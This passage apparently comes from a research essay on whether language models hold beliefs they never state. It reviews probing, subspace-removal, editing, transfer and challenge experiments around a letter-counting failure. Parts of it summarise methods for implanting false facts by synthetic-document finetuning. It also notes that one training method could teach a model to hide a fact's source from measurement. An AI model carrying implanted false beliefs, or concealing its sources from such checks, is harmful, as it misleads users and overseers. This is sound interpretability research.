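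The definition is reasonable for detecting lies, where researchers need a model to have shown that it can give the right answer. But it rules out the possibility that a model believes something it has never said, which the argument for belief leaves open. A detector could score perfectly on these benchmarks and then rate "There are three i's in 'distribution'" as true in a model that has only ever answered "1". Under the definition, that rating would have to count as a false alarm, though someone who thinks the model believes there are three would count it as a discovery.

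## Experiments that can tell belief from unused information

On accounts that let a model believe something it never asserts, an experimental result supports such a belief only if it is more likely when the model believes the answer than when the network merely carries information about it. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of belief after the result = odds before × P(result if the model believes it) / P(result if it only carries the information).

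Even a very accurate probe can provide little evidence that a model believes what it represents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of belief starts at 20 percent. If the probe would succeed 95 percent of the time given belief and 90 percent of the time given unused information, its success raises that probability only to 21 percent. A result that would occur 80 percent of the time given belief and 10 percent of the time given unused information would raise it to 67 percent.

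### Decoding with controls

Decoding is the weakest test, but researchers usually need it to know where to intervene. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared linear probes with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions. One task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes did well, but so did classifiers that used only which words the text contained. The probes' success is therefore no evidence that the models had identified who wrote the texts.

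The models also judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes identified the true ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers. The base models' results are a clear case of unused information, though the probes alone can't show whether those models took the statements to be true.

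Laubrock measured the answers in a way that would also suit letter counts. A model can favour one reply so strongly that it always gives it, while its probabilities still distinguish the cases. For the letter count, a researcher could calculate log P("3") − log P("1") for words with three i's and words with one, and find the AUROC of that difference. Signal detection theory converts this into a sensitivity,

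d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and 0.76 gives about 1. Adding the same push towards "1" for every word leaves d′ unchanged. If Qwen answered "1" every time but had a clearly positive d′, the count would be influencing its output probabilities, and no surgery would be needed to show it. Datta and colleagues measured accuracy and the gap between the chosen answer's probability and the right one's, neither of which settles this.

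When a probe fails, the model may lack the information or may represent it in a form the probe can't detect. The failure is strong evidence against Premise 1 only if the same kind of probe succeeds on comparable information in the same model.

### The same judgment under different instructions

A more demanding control keeps the question and proposed answer fixed and changes only how the model must reply. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a proposed answer, then asked either whether the answer was correct or whether it was incorrect. A model that judges the answer to be correct should say "Yes" in the first case and "No" in the second. A probe that only detects the upcoming "Yes" will therefore misclassify the model's judgment in the second case.

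Their probe, which they call a readout, is a direction in the final layer's activations. They computed it using the ordinary question, by subtracting the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. Across 14 combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC was 0.815 for the ordinary question but 0.650 for the negated one.

To find the part of w that depended on the instruction, Jang and colleagues recorded the model's state for the same input under two instructions and subtracted one from the other. They did this for many inputs and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which the differences varied most. These directions, usually about eight of them, form the columns of a matrix E and span what the researchers call the expression subspace. The part of w inside that subspace is EEᵀw, so removing it leaves

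(I − EEᵀ)w = w − EEᵀw,

where I is the identity matrix. They call the score along this new direction the isolated judgment.

A made-up example with two numbers per state shows why this can work. The first number is +1 if the model judges the answer right and −1 if wrong. The second is +1 if the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 if "No".

| Question | Model's judgment | State | Score along w = (1, 1) | Score after removal, along (1, 0) |
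| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct? | right | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Correct? | wrong | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Incorrect? | right | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect? | wrong | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The original readout can't separate right from wrong answers under the negated question. For the same answer, the states under the two questions differ by (0, 2) or (0, −2), so E is the single direction (0, 1). Removing it from w leaves (1, 0), which separates right from wrong answers under both questions. We can find E without knowing which answers are right.

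In the real models, removing E raised the AUROC under negation from 0.650 to 0.802, almost matching a readout trained on the negated question (0.805). Jang and colleagues had found E without using the negated correctness question, taking their examples of negation from two other tasks. When they tested those tasks in turn, the AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.827 for whether one statement follows from another and from 0.480 to 0.891 for whether a response is safe. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference.

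On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's replies ranked answers well under the ordinary question (0.838) but slightly worse than chance under the negated one (0.432). The isolated judgment still scored 0.835 under the negated question. Halfway through the network, even the unmodified readout did equally well under both questions on average, and it deteriorated only in later layers. This is among the better evidence for a judgment separate from its expression, because the judgment can be read from the same pass that produces the wrong reply.

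The main test has an important limit because Jang and colleagues fitted the readout to benchmark labels of which answers were correct. The readout might therefore be combining signs of correctness that the model itself never uses as a judgment.

They therefore also fitted a readout to the model's own "Yes" and "No" verdicts under the ordinary question, without an answer key. After they removed the expression subspace, the readout predicted those verdicts from states recorded under the negated question with a median AUROC of 0.925, up from 0.354 before removal. Where the model's two verdicts contradicted each other, the isolated judgment matched the one given under the ordinary question (0.953).

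This comes closer to measuring the model's view, but it assumes that the ordinary verdict is the real one. A readout fitted to the negated verdicts might predict those just as well. The causal evidence is also incomplete. Steering along the original readout in a middle layer raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points between the lowest and highest doses, but the researchers report no such test of the isolated direction, so we don't know how much the model relies on it. These models also state their judgment when the question is simple, whereas Qwen gets the letter count wrong even when asked a simple question.

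### Removing the suppressing component

The next test disables the part of the network that seems to suppress the answer. Researchers first have to show that this part does suppress the answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) started from the conjecture that late MLPs suppressed one of two answers, but patching showed that they mainly promoted the other.

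Suppose that removing a late component makes a model output the right letter counts. The answers must vary correctly with the word to rule out the possibility that the removal only created a new default answer, since a model that always output "3" would be right on every word with three i's. Removing other components of similar size should also have less effect. Passing both checks would show that the network had information about the count in a form its remaining layers could turn into an answer.

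That is availability, which falls short of belief for two reasons. First, the operation creates a different system, which may use information that the original model ignored. Second, an answer can be available without the model taking it to be true. Someone who recites a phone number under hypnosis must have stored it, but they might have stored it as a friend's wrong guess.

Removal can also bring out wrong answers. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports that late layers sometimes correct errors made in the middle of the network, and that weakening those layers exposes the errors. If models believed every answer that removal brings out, these models would believe the errors they normally correct.

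Retraining raises the same problem. Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, in some cases adding about 2,000 examples of judging who wrote a news text. The correctly labelled examples improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages. Probe results at the text itself changed little. So a small amount of training can determine whether a model gives right or wrong answers from similar information.

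If removing the component doesn't make the model output the answer, the model may still represent it. Several components may promote the same habitual response, so removing one leaves the others active. Or the answer may never have been converted into a form that later layers can read. A negative result is mainly evidence against the claim that this particular component was blocking an answer the model would otherwise have given.

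### Editing the encoded answer

Researchers could change an encoded count from 3 to 2 and check whether this affects the model's answers to related questions, its stated confidence and its later reasoning. If nothing in its behaviour changes and the edit worked, the model was probably not using the count.

The closest experimental result to this test for letter counts comes from a model that takes images as well as text. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered InternVL2-1B along directions taken from probes that recover the number of objects in a picture. Accuracy improved on all four synthetic datasets at moderate steering strengths and collapsed when the steering was too strong. Later layers can therefore use a count written along those directions, but the result doesn't show that they were using the model's own count before steering, because the paper used the true count to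 choose the direction.

To count as evidence, an edit also has to correct more answers than a random edit does. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), models almost always chose the right direction of cause and effect when the options were A and B, but confidently gave wrong answers when they had to say yes or no. Adding an average correcting direction to Qwen2.5-7B fixed 8 of the 42 wrong answers, or 19 percent. A random control fixed 31 percent, apparently because scrambling the model's internal state made it lean towards "Yes".

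*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring that deleting a piece of information and reversing it each reduce the right answer's advantage by more than every random edit of the same length. Both edits did so, by 2.4 and 7.2 in average log-probability. The paper also warns that an edit can change the answer without changing the fact representation being measured, so researchers have to check both. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) controls for strength, testing whether steering along a direction still works when the push is no larger than the change the model's own activations undergo.

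Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give the best example of an edited count in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they used the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They showed the model short passages broken into lines of similar width. In one case, it correctly reported a width of 46 characters. When they swapped the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, it reported 65. They also asked for the first letter of the number, and the same edit changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model therefore used the same internal count both to report the width and to make a simple inference from it.

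The edit had no effect when the model only had to continue the passage. Claude still broke the line at about the right column, and no number words appeared in the lens, so it must have been tracking the width in some other form. That form resembles a subdoxastic state because it guides one automatic process, although a question about the width can bring the information into wider use. Qwen could likewise be using letter counts even if an edit along a lens direction had no effect.

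### Transfer to other tasks

An internal state that a model uses for several tasks looks more like a belief than one that affects a single token. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the internal representation of France with that of China in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and the same replacement changed all three answers. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the method produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers by a separate route or the lens just represents them badly.

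This shows that different tasks can use the same concept, but a concept such as France is not a proposition. To test propositions, researchers can teach a model a false statement and see what else changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 statements in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a false report about a golfer's career, and others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

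Researchers compared three methods of implanting a false fact in a language model. The first described the false fact in a system prompt. The second edited the model's weights directly to replace one association with another. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true.

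To test the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one. The false claim carried over to these tasks when it was introduced through prompting or training on documents, but mostly did not when it was introduced by editing the weights directly. Direct editing often changed one consequence of the claim without changing the others. An intervention that changes only the answer to a direct question may therefore not have given the model a new belief.

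Failure to transfer is harder to interpret when a model is bad at the other task. If Qwen can't reliably compare two numbers, researchers can learn little about its letter count by asking whether "distribution" has more i's than t's. They would first have to check that it can compare the numbers when the prompt supplies both.

### Stability under challenge

A system prompt can make a model use a false fact in many contexts, so transfer alone doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance. Slocum and colleagues therefore put the models under pressure. They told the models to answer from common sense because their training had included something false, asked them to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models with the fact in their prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was obviously false, and some argued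 back. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference.

Some of the pressure tested obedience as well as belief, because a model told to ignore what it was taught might comply by dropping a claim that it still represents as true. Results also differed between tests. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

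The researchers' third kind of evidence came from probes of the models' internal activations. A standard truth probe classified most implanted statements as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so even for statements implanted through a prompt, which the models abandoned under pressure. The researchers then trained stricter probes to separate 20 implanted falsehoods from true statements in Llama-3.1-8B. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may still believe a falsehood that a probe can detect, since the generated documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

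Implanting facts is useful because experimenters know what they taught the model. But these models state the fact when asked, so the study tests expressed beliefs. A closer match to the letter-counting case would be a model trained on documents that mention the three i's in an invented word, "brindilisk", and then trained to answer "1" when asked for the count. A useful test for hidden belief should distinguish this model from one that had only learned to answer "1".

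In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make one model believe any fact that appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with a tag before each document containing the fact it was about, and then tested the model on facts it had not seen. A response counted towards the "belief rate" if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

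Part of that rise may reflect replies that use the fact without naming its source. In another test, the original model followed the tagged fact in 30 percent of replies but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent. The trained models also abandoned their facts when challenged more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by using the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but the trained model treated the false fact much like a true one. This is consistent with belief, but also with a model that had stopped assessing the facts at all. The researchers then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, which raised the belief rate further. They warn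 that this reward could teach the model to hide the source without changing what it believes, and that training against a measure of belief makes the measure less trustworthy.

Internal measures can also fail when a user challenges the model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) steered a model along a direction that made it call statements factual in simple contexts. For questions about chakras, the same steering had opposite effects with an empty prompt and in a long conversation. So a truth probe's score could drop after a user objects even if the model's belief hasn't changed.

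### The tests, the theories and the letter count

What a test result shows depends on which of the three main accounts of belief is correct. The middle columns of the table show what a positive result would mean under each account, and the last column summarizes the current evidence about the letter-counting models.

| Test | Belief as an internal state | Belief as dispositions | Belief as the best interpretation | Letter counting |
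| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding with controls | The model carries the information | No direct support | Evidence only for an interpreter who can look inside, such as Lewis's | Decoding measured; no control for spelling clues |
| Removing the suppressing component | The answer is available to the remaining layers | A masked disposition, if a lasting part of the model can be a mask | Little support, since the original model behaves as before | Not measured |
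| Editing the answer | The model uses the state; strong support if several inferences change | Shows what produces the dispositions | Helps Lewis's interpreter trace the causes of behaviour | Not measured |
| Transfer to other tasks | The state is integrated with others | Direct support | Direct support, if the belief predicts the new answers | Not measured |
| Stability under challenge | The state persists as a belief should | Direct support | Direct support | Not measured |

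Datta and colleagues aimed to identify failures and did not test fixes. Their patching copied whole activations between prompts, so it does not count as an editing experiment. Venkatesh replaced a late MLP's output in Llama-3.2-3B and got a partly positive removal result, but the task was counting apples rather than letters.

The theories could also disagree about what the missing results show. Suppose removing a late component made Qwen count correctly, but the unedited model's answers to related questions never depended on the count. Someone who accepts that a model's own components can lastingly mask a disposition might credit Qwen with a hidden one. A representationalist would still need evidence that Qwen uses the count, and Dennett would have no new behavior to predict. If the unedited model's answers to related questions did follow the true count, all three accounts would give some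 reason to ascribe the belief, even if Qwen still answered "1" to "How many?"

The behavioural part of that experiment is easy to run because it needs only prompts and no access to activations. Researchers could ask a model about words whose counts differ, check that its answers vary with the count, and repeat the questions after objecting to its answers.
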